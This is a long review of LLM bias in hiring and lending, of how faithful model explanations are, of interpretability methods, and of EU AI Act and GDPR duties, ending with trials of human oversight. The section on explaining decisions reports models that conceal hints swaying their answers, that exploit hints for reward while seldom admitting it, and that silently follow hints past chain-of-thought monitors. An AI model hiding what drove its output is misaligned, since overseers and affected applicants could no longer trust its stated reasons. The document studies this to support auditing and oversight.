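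Bias can also appear in how a model explains a decision. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, wrote 80 scenarios, 20 each on hiring, medical triage, credit and criminal justice. Each scenario stated the decision, for example that a bank had rejected a loan, and the model only had to explain it. Veldanda then changed the person's gender, ethnicity, age or religion and compared the two explanations. Because the scenarios fixed the decisions, the study does not measure whether models decide differently for different groups.

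Veldanda reports statistically significant disparities on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty, with extremely small p-values. These results are much weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because the tests use the absolute difference between two explanations, so 20 words more and 20 words fewer both count as a disparity of 20. Two texts by an LLM almost always differ somewhat, and absolute differences cannot cancel out, so comparing explanations for two men with equally common names would probably also have given a significant result. Veldanda did not include such a baseline.

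Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote several paragraphs for one person and fewer than ten words for another, but a limit on response length may explain these extreme results. Veldanda capped each response at 512 tokens, then deleted the model's written reasoning before measuring the rest. If the reasoning used up most of the limit, the model had little room left for the explanation, whatever the person's name.

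The signed differences are more informative. On average, women received explanations 17 words longer than men's, with about one more distinct reason. Muslims received about 1.5 fewer reasons than Christians, but this figure comes from eight scenarios run on five models. Explanations did not differ significantly by ethnicity. Four of the 25 signed comparisons were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. The results suggest that explanations may differ by gender and perhaps by religion, and that the test should be repeated with more cases, but they do not establish that minorities generally receive worse explanations.

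Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to inform the deployer, such as the bank or the hospital. Veldanda's summary wrongly describes it as requiring explanations that let people understand and contest decisions. A borrower's right to an explanation comes from Article 86, and she has to ask the deployer for it. The summary also gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement, but the July 2026 amendment postponed Article 13 for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027.

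### Why a solved benchmark proves little

Current models do very well on question-and-answer bias tests such as BBQ, where one Claude model had a bias score near zero. Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025), whose work Keita and colleagues review, found negligible bias in benchmark answers but pronounced bias in advice on salary negotiations. Bai and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models that pass explicit tests of bias still show stereotypes when comparing two candidates.

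One reason is that BBQ questions have right answers, which developers can train a model to give. A CV has no single correct score, so a grader cannot mark a small shift, such as a 7 instead of an 8, as wrong.

Such shifts matter most when few people are selected. The Japanese gap is only 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is typical of the models in that study. If the employer interviews the top 5%, about 5.6% of the women and 4.5% of the men get an interview, which makes the women about a quarter more likely to get one.

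### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. When Hoffstedde and colleagues instructed their models, in Japanese, to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely, the women's advantage fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, which could be chance. Llama 3.3 showed significant bias only after the instruction. They tried one wording, but Karvonen and Marks tried four, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and all four failed to some degree when the prompt included realistic context.

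Giving models a fairer persona does not reliably reduce bias either. In some runs, Keita and colleagues told the models that they were senior HR experts with formal training in fairness. The men's advantage shrank somewhat in three models and grew in two. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues asked the models for a short reason before each score, and the average difference between the best- and worst-placed groups rose slightly, from 6.3 to 7.2 percentage points. Some models improved and others got worse, so the rise may be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a benefit.

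Removing names looked far more effective in an experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues, but the name was the only sign of gender in their CVs, which is rarely true of a real CV. When software replaced every name with a placeholder, the male and female versions of each CV became the same text, so the gender gap almost vanished. Even with identical text and a temperature of zero, the two versions received different scores in 17% of pairs, so a single applicant's score remained unreliable after the gap had almost vanished.

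The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the CVs that contained it, apparently because its safety training reacted to a marker for private information. An employer who used the placeholder to protect privacy without testing for this might have lost a similar share of its applicants.

Tan and colleagues found that models inferred ethnicity almost perfectly from the details left on a CV after names were removed. For Gemini 3 Flash, the languages listed were enough by themselves, and hobbies and activities revealed gender. Karvonen and Marks found that a line about an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, also shifted decisions. A provider could delete these details as well, but some are qualifications. A nurse who speaks Malay may be the best candidate for a ward with Malay-speaking patients.

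Another approach is to change the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and Marks recorded the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it reads a text, for texts about men and about women. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, that roughly represents gender. They did the same for race. For each new text, they then changed the activations v at every layer:

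v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the activations lie along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about men average 4 on this measure and texts about women average 2, the formula sets the value to 3 for every text. It leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, so in principle the model keeps the information about the applicant's experience.

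This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every set-up, and usually below 1. It also worked when the college was the only clue to race, although the researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of invented scenarios. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version, which set the measure to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to produce valid answers.

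Correcting the model internally is the most convincing of the four remedies, but few hiring firms can do it because it requires access to the inside of the model, which the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not give their customers. A firm could switch to an open model, or a developer could offer the correction as a setting. The experiment also covered only two groups for race and two for gender, and did not test for bias by age or disability. Even if a model's decisions do not depend on names, its error rates can still differ between groups.

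### From a measured gap to unlawful discrimination

All of these experiments use partly invented cases. The Japanese CVs describe American careers that Claude rewrote, and Gemini wrote the CVs for Singapore. Keita and colleagues did not name a vacancy when they asked models to estimate salaries. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical hobbies. Their result for languages may partly reflect the real value of Mandarin in Singapore, even though no advertisement required it.

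The groups compared in these studies are a poor match for Europe, because most of the studies use American categories and names and none covers an EU labour market. Keita and colleagues included Arab applicants, whom most earlier work on LLMs left out. But none of the studies tests Roma or Turkish names, so a provider selling a hiring tool in Slovakia or Germany has to design its own test. Most of the models tested are also small or superseded, and Gao and colleagues switched off the written reasoning that current models normally use.

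Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) explain in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* that Article 10 of the AI Act concerns biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The Act therefore does not treat every measured difference as a fault. EU equality law distinguishes between treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic and applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without good justification. A model that lowers a score when only the name changes from male to female comes close to the first, because nothing else in the CV could justify the difference. If the model rewards knowledge of Mandarin, the employer may be able to justify the result by the needs of the job.

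The size of a gap does not determine whether there was unlawful discrimination either. Keita and colleagues compare their results with the EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which requires a joint pay assessment when an unexplained gender pay gap reaches 5%. Their gaps of 1% to 2.8% fall below that, but the threshold applies to actual pay, not to a model's suggestions. A court would want to know whether the employer used the score, which a laboratory test cannot establish. An average gap of zero does not defeat an individual claim, because an employer whose tool rejected a woman because of her name cannot defend itself by showing that the tool also rejected a man because of his.

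## Experiments on explaining a model's decisions

A woman who suspects that she was refused a loan because of her name needs to know what actually caused the refusal. The LLM behind the decision can write her a plausible reason. A tester can change parts of her application and see which changes affect the decision, and a researcher with access to the network can study its calculations. People call all of these explanations, but they fail in different ways.

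| Explanation | How it comes about | How researchers test its faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The model writes them, before or after its answer | Add something that sways the answer and check whether the text mentions it, or corrupt the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes |
| Input attribution | Software alters parts of the input and reruns the model | Remove the parts it ranks highest and check that the output changes more than when other parts go |
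| Mechanistic account | Researchers trace calculations inside the network | Switch off the component they hold responsible and see whether the output changes as they predicted |

A model's stated reasons are the easiest explanation of its decisions to obtain, but researchers often overestimate how much they explain. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

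### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted clues in prompts to language models, for example by arranging sample questions so that the positions of the right answers formed a pattern. The clues swayed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them.

Unlike those models, the two that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had special training in reasoning. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and counted how often the models' reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

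Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. If the answer switched to that option, Young counted it as influenced by the hint. With the five text hints, this happened 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained very little of the difference.

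| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A hidden tag lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models mentioned a stolen answer key far more often than they mentioned an earlier opinion. This is a problem for lending, because a credit file is much more likely to contain an earlier refusal or a colleague's doubts than stolen information.

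However, some of the answers that did not acknowledge the hint may not have been influenced by it. Young compared each hinted answer with a single unhinted one, so an answer that would have changed anyway also counts as influenced. The sixth hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and answers still switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance caused that many switches in the "chose this before" runs too, the hint did not influence 186 of those 650 answers, and the acknowledgment rate among the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

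The measured rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, probably because of blunter hints, a different version of the model and a more generous definition. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) classified the same answers by more than one method. One method accepted almost any mention of the hint, while another used a Claude model to judge whether the reasoning relied on it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the first method gave a rate of 97% and the second 54%. Much of the difference presumably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor and then claims to reach the same answer independently. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the lenient method and seventh by the strict one, so a vendor's claim that its model is "90% faithful" means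 little unless the vendor also states how it measured faithfulness.

The final text a customer sees may disclose less than the model's reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of the influenced answers, but the final text did so in only 28.6%. For GPT-oss-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, since nobody asked them to explain their answers and the answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. Still, a bank that passes on only the final text would omit most of what the reasoning had disclosed.

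Because planted hints are artificial, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary prompts instead and looked for contradictions between a model's answers. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, and gives a new argument each time, at least one of the arguments did not determine the answer. Models trained to reason did better than others on such tests, but still failed some.

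### When a model has to show its working

Written reasoning can still be useful despite these results. METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), asks whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, which is a lower standard than completeness. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad. People who do a long sum on paper leave a usable record of the sum, even if the paper doesn't show why they were doing it.

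Emmons and colleagues (2025) turned this into a testable claim. Producing one token takes a single pass through the network, and only so much calculation fits into one pass. If following a hint takes more than that, the model has to write the steps down, where a monitor can see them. They confirmed this for Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models from six families, using 60 questions that each model could normally answer correctly. A simple hint was a tag containing a wrong answer. For a complex hint, the model had to work out an arithmetic rule to find which option it pointed to. The measure was:

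Δ = share of answers that silently follow the hint − share that pick the same option without a hint

With simple hints, Δ ranged from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models, including GPT-5.5 at 0.05, or three questions out of 60. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 0.17, but it received a different kind of complex hint, so its result is hard to compare with the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints but almost always disclosed doing so.

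The experiment doesn't show whether a model failed to decode the hint or decoded it and didn't use it. Models also differ in how much they can work out in one pass. Most of the models needed written working to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 did almost as well without it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so tests of older models don't show how much newer ones can do this way.

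More encouragingly, Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out their working even when they didn't need to, and that silent following did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and complex hint type. But training seems to have produced this habit and could remove it. In OLMo-3, the one model family whose intermediate versions they could examine, a training stage based on preferred answers made the model follow hints less often. When it did follow one, however, it was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present the result as its own.

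The argument from necessity gives a lender the least protection against discrimination, where protection matters most. An LLM may need written working to add up a year of debts from bank statements, but it can mark an application down because of a surname or a postcode without writing anything. The written reasoning can therefore contain a correct sum and leave out the effect of the surname or postcode, and a reader will find it convincing because the sum is right.

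### Changing the input and rerunning the model

Input attribution doesn't rely on the model's own text. The simplest version deletes one fact at a time from the input and records how the output changes. This fails when either of two facts is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a system refuses anyone with a missed payment or a large debt, and an applicant has both. Deleting either one doesn't change the refusal, so neither appears to have mattered.

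A common remedy is the Shapley value, from game theory. Software adds the facts one by one in every possible order and averages the change each fact causes when added. In this example, whichever fact comes first triggers the refusal. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each receives a value of ½. With 20 facts there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations to run, so in practice the software samples some of them. An LLM's output also varies randomly, so each combination needs several runs.

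A value of ½ divides responsibility fairly but is poor advice, because the applicant needs to know that she must clear both problems. She could learn this directly from a counterfactual explanation, which would show that the system would have accepted her with no missed payment and a smaller debt.

The edited files also have to be realistic. If the tester deletes a salary, the model may react to the gap in the file rather than to the lower income, much as GPT-4o refused to assess CVs with a placeholder for the name. If she lowers the debt on the application form but leaves the old repayments in the bank statements, the file will contradict itself. A careful tester can solve most of these problems. The method's great advantage is that it works on the finished product without access to the model's parameters.

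### Features and circuits

Researchers had largely given up on understanding a network by examining its neurons, the small units that each compute one number, because many neurons responded to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). In one image model, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Each item is a "feature", which ideally stands for one concept, such as "missed payment". If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder approximates it as:

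x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the pattern of activations for one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training rewards a close match to x and penalises large or numerous strengths, so nearly all of them are zero. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

In circuit tracing, researchers replace parts of the network with features, calculate how strongly each feature influences the others on a given prompt, and map the paths that lead to the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that when a model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. Its answer was correct, but its explanation did not match the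 computation that the researchers had traced.

This success was on a very small scale. Understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words, while a credit file contains thousands. Anthropic also warned that some of what researchers see may come from the tools instead of the model.

A more basic problem with autoencoders is that their copy of a model's internal activity is inexact, and the error is larger than it looks. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activity with the copy from a leading autoencoder of the time made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The labels given to features can also mislead. Anthropic found two features that both activated on the word "green" in similar texts but affected the model's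 behaviour differently. An auditor who found a feature labelled "postcode" would therefore still have to switch it off to see whether the score changed.

Leading laboratories have since lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a joint post describing their move away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards specific safety problems. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team there now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not write down and on finding the causes of particular incidents. One of its newer tools, the Jacobian lens, translates a model's activations into what Anthropic calls unspoken words, which name the concepts the model is using. Such a tool could eventually help to investigate a disputed decision,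 but finding the concept "foreign" inside a model would not prove that the concept lowered a score.

### The return to single neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire renews the case for interpreting individual neurons and argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread its early examples. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had put the interpretable share at about 1.7%.

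Part of that jump comes from better tools and newer models, and part from a broader definition of one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts the weaker responses as related, which seems reasonable, but another rater could disagree. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and the 90% is best read that way.

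In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but most of these neurons represented something related to the fact.

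Two other studies support the practical case for analysing neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as compact a description as autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A judge model could use a description to tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, and it is fairly easy to guess that a "Colorado" neuron will not activate on a random paragraph. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and used its description to simulate its behaviour. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

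Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92% of the activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Reading a loan file of 3,000 tokens would thus involve some 860 million neuron activations in the largest model. Each one might be interpretable, but somebody would still have to find the few that decided the case and test them.

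Researchers may no longer need a second, inexact network before they can start interpreting a model, because they can study its neurons directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models, although they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. This work does not yet let a bank explain an individual refusal, especially when the model is closed.

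### What the law asks for

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the software vendor to give the bank instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that create risks and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must also report performance for particular groups, where appropriate, and, where applicable, contain information that helps the deployer interpret the output. All of this information concerns how the system behaves, which a vendor can establish by testing. Finding out whether it helps a loan officer catch a mistake requires trials with users.

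Article 86 gives a borrower the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the borrower must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human makes the decision, as long as they base it on the system's output.

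The phrase "main elements" is hard to interpret. If an officer weighs a score against other documents, the main elements are plausibly the score and those documents. But if the decision rests on the score alone, "your score was too low" would name the only element without explaining anything. A court would probably want a fuller explanation, and existing data protection case law suggests what it would include.

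Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides one for fully automated decisions, since its Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The assessment firm then sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

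The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. In a case like hers, a national court could find that an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result was sufficiently transparent and intelligible. If a company believes that the information includes trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally defeat the right to an explanation was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

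Two parts of the judgment fit LLMs surprisingly well. The bank cannot supply a list of parameters, but this matters less than it seems because the list would be useless to a borrower. The Court's suggestion about varying the data also describes a counterfactual test. The word "actually" is harder to satisfy, because a fluent reason does not count if it played no part in the decision. The judgment does not discuss LLMs, and a network without explicit rules may have no "principles" in the ordinary sense, so it is uncertain how strictly courts will apply that phrase to one.

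A bank cannot easily avoid the GDPR by buying credit scores from another firm. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment the CJEU treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. The firm that produces the score must then provide an explanation too.

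### A refused loan

Suppose an LLM-based system scores loan applications from 0 to 100, and the bank's software refuses everyone below 60. An applicant scores 52. The model's stated reason is that she has been in her job for only eight months. Before giving her this reason, the bank runs her file 100 times unchanged and 100 times with each of three edits. The figures are invented and assume that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

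| Change to the file | Average score | Runs that reach 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 4% |
| Three years in the job instead of eight months | 54 | 9% |
| Debts of €4,000 instead of €9,000 | 63 | 75% |
| A postcode in a richer district | 57 | 25% |

The margin of error for a difference between two averages is about 1.2 points, so time in the job has a real but small effect. If the applicant relied on the stated reason and waited two years, the system would still refuse her nine times out of ten. Paying off debt would help far more. Because of the postcode result, the bank now has to tell her that the system used her address, and it may have to defend itself against a claim of indirect discrimination. Relying on a stated reason would have hidden the use of her address, which is a good argument against doing so.

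With these results and its own records, the bank can meet most of its duties without knowing anything about neurons:

- Under Article 13, the vendor can tell the bank how accurate the scores are, how much they vary between runs and which kinds of information move them.
- Under Article 86, the bank can tell the applicant that the score decided the matter, where the cut-off lay and which facts in her file lowered the score most.
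- Under the GDPR, it can list the personal data the system used and say how different data would have changed the result.

The bank can't prove by experiment that a factor had no influence. It can only show that the effect of her surname, for example, was too small to detect in a given number of runs. A complete mechanistic account might do better, but nobody can yet produce one for a file of this length.

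Some of the reasons a model gives are especially unreliable. A model's statement that it ignored a loan applicant's nationality is very weak evidence that it did, because models often leave out factors that influenced their output. If the bank asks the model the next day why it refused the loan, the answer is new text from a new run and may have no connection with the original calculation. The reason does not become more reliable when a loan officer copies it into a letter and signs it.

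Repeated runs also reveal cases that have no good explanation. If her average score had been exactly 60, the system would have accepted her in about half of the runs, and nothing in her file would explain a refusal. It would be accurate to tell her that she was close to the line and unlucky, but that is hard to defend as a principle. A bank could avoid such refusals by averaging several runs and sending close cases to an employee.

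If a bank uses a model to refuse someone and the developer replaces the model before she complains, tests on the new version do not explain the refusal. The bank should therefore run the tests when it refuses someone, or keep access to the version it used.

A bank could also give the LLM a smaller role. Young cites work by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a problem into program code and ordinary software then solves it, so the code is a faithful record of how the answer came about. The bank could similarly have the LLM extract income, debts and missed payments from the documents and let a fixed formula calculate the score. The LLM might still misread a bank statement, but the applicant could check those three figures against her own.

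## Trials of people who use or supervise models

A bank that sends close cases to a loan officer relies on that officer to notice when the model is wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on people in the same way, treating human oversight as a safeguard against risks that remain after the other requirements are met. Researchers have tested how well this works with patients, doctors, bankers and people choosing job candidates.

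### What Article 14 requires

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows that the amendments of July 2026 left these rules unchanged.

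As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people in charge to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar

A stop button matters little in a CV-screening tool but more in an agent that acts faster than anyone can review its actions. The Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

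Under the AI Act's clause on automation bias, the provider must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias but need not show that they resist it, so a standing warning on the recruiter's screen might satisfy the wording. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. The provider designs the screen, but the employer, as deployer, decides how long a recruiter has to review each CV.

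### Patients with a capable adviser

People who consult a chatbot must decide whether to accept what it tells them, as overseers must, though they are not overseers in the legal sense. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

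When given the full descriptions, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right course of action in roughly 43% of cases, about as often as the control group.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out symptoms. Participants then left about half or more of these relevant suggestions out of their final answers. The models named 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

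The model's inconsistent answers made this worse. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A provider therefore can't substitute simulated users for real ones. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond with better questions, but only another trial with people can show whether that closes the gap.

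### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

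Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the gap came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

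The trial's title attributes the gap to automation bias, but the design cannot separate that bias from the effect of losing good advice, because no group worked without an LLM. A doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have lacked the good advice that the other group received, and would probably have scored lower for that reason alone. Bad advice can, however, be worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below an unassisted baseline.

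Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

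*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce this bias. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training received six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average judgement of three LLMs from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

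Unlike a standing warning, the traffic light shows the doctor which case to check. However, the trial does not show whether the light or the benchmark figure made the difference. Planted errors may also make the method look better than it is, because other LLMs have no particular reason to make the same errors. If several models make the same unplanted mistake, the doctor will see a green light.

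### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct racial bias in a hiring tool. The 528 participants were American internet users, not professional recruiters, and the tool's recommendations came from simulated LLMs, as the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) calls them. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and independent judges had rated their work histories about equally good. The moderate levels of bias in the recommendations copied those of real embedding models.

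The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager, were:

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

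Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and corrected severe bias only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by it. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the task seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

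It would be unfair to call the participants careless, because the qualified candidates were equally good and following the tool did not mean choosing a worse one. Each participant saw only one moderately and one severely biased shortlist, and two recommended white candidates on a single shortlist do not prove bias. An overseer who reviews cases one at a time cannot see a pattern that appears only across hundreds of them.

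*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The models were random forests, which combine many simple decision trees and are simpler than LLMs. The researchers trained them on data from 528 people who had done sums against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs drawn from this group, and earned more if a person they had chosen had done well.

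One group of professionals worked without AI, a second had a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those with the fair model did not, and those with the generic model discriminated against women. Italians were also disadvantaged in the generic-model group. The professionals followed the two models equally often.

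This trial is close to a direct test of the awareness that Article 14 calls for. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed, with plus and minus signs, how each applicant's gender and nationality had affected the grade. The professionals could override any recommendation, yet the model's bias still affected their decisions.

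Even when two applicants' grades were far apart, participants chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the behaviour to "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias. Evidently, people can still adopt a model's biases when they reject much of its useful advice.

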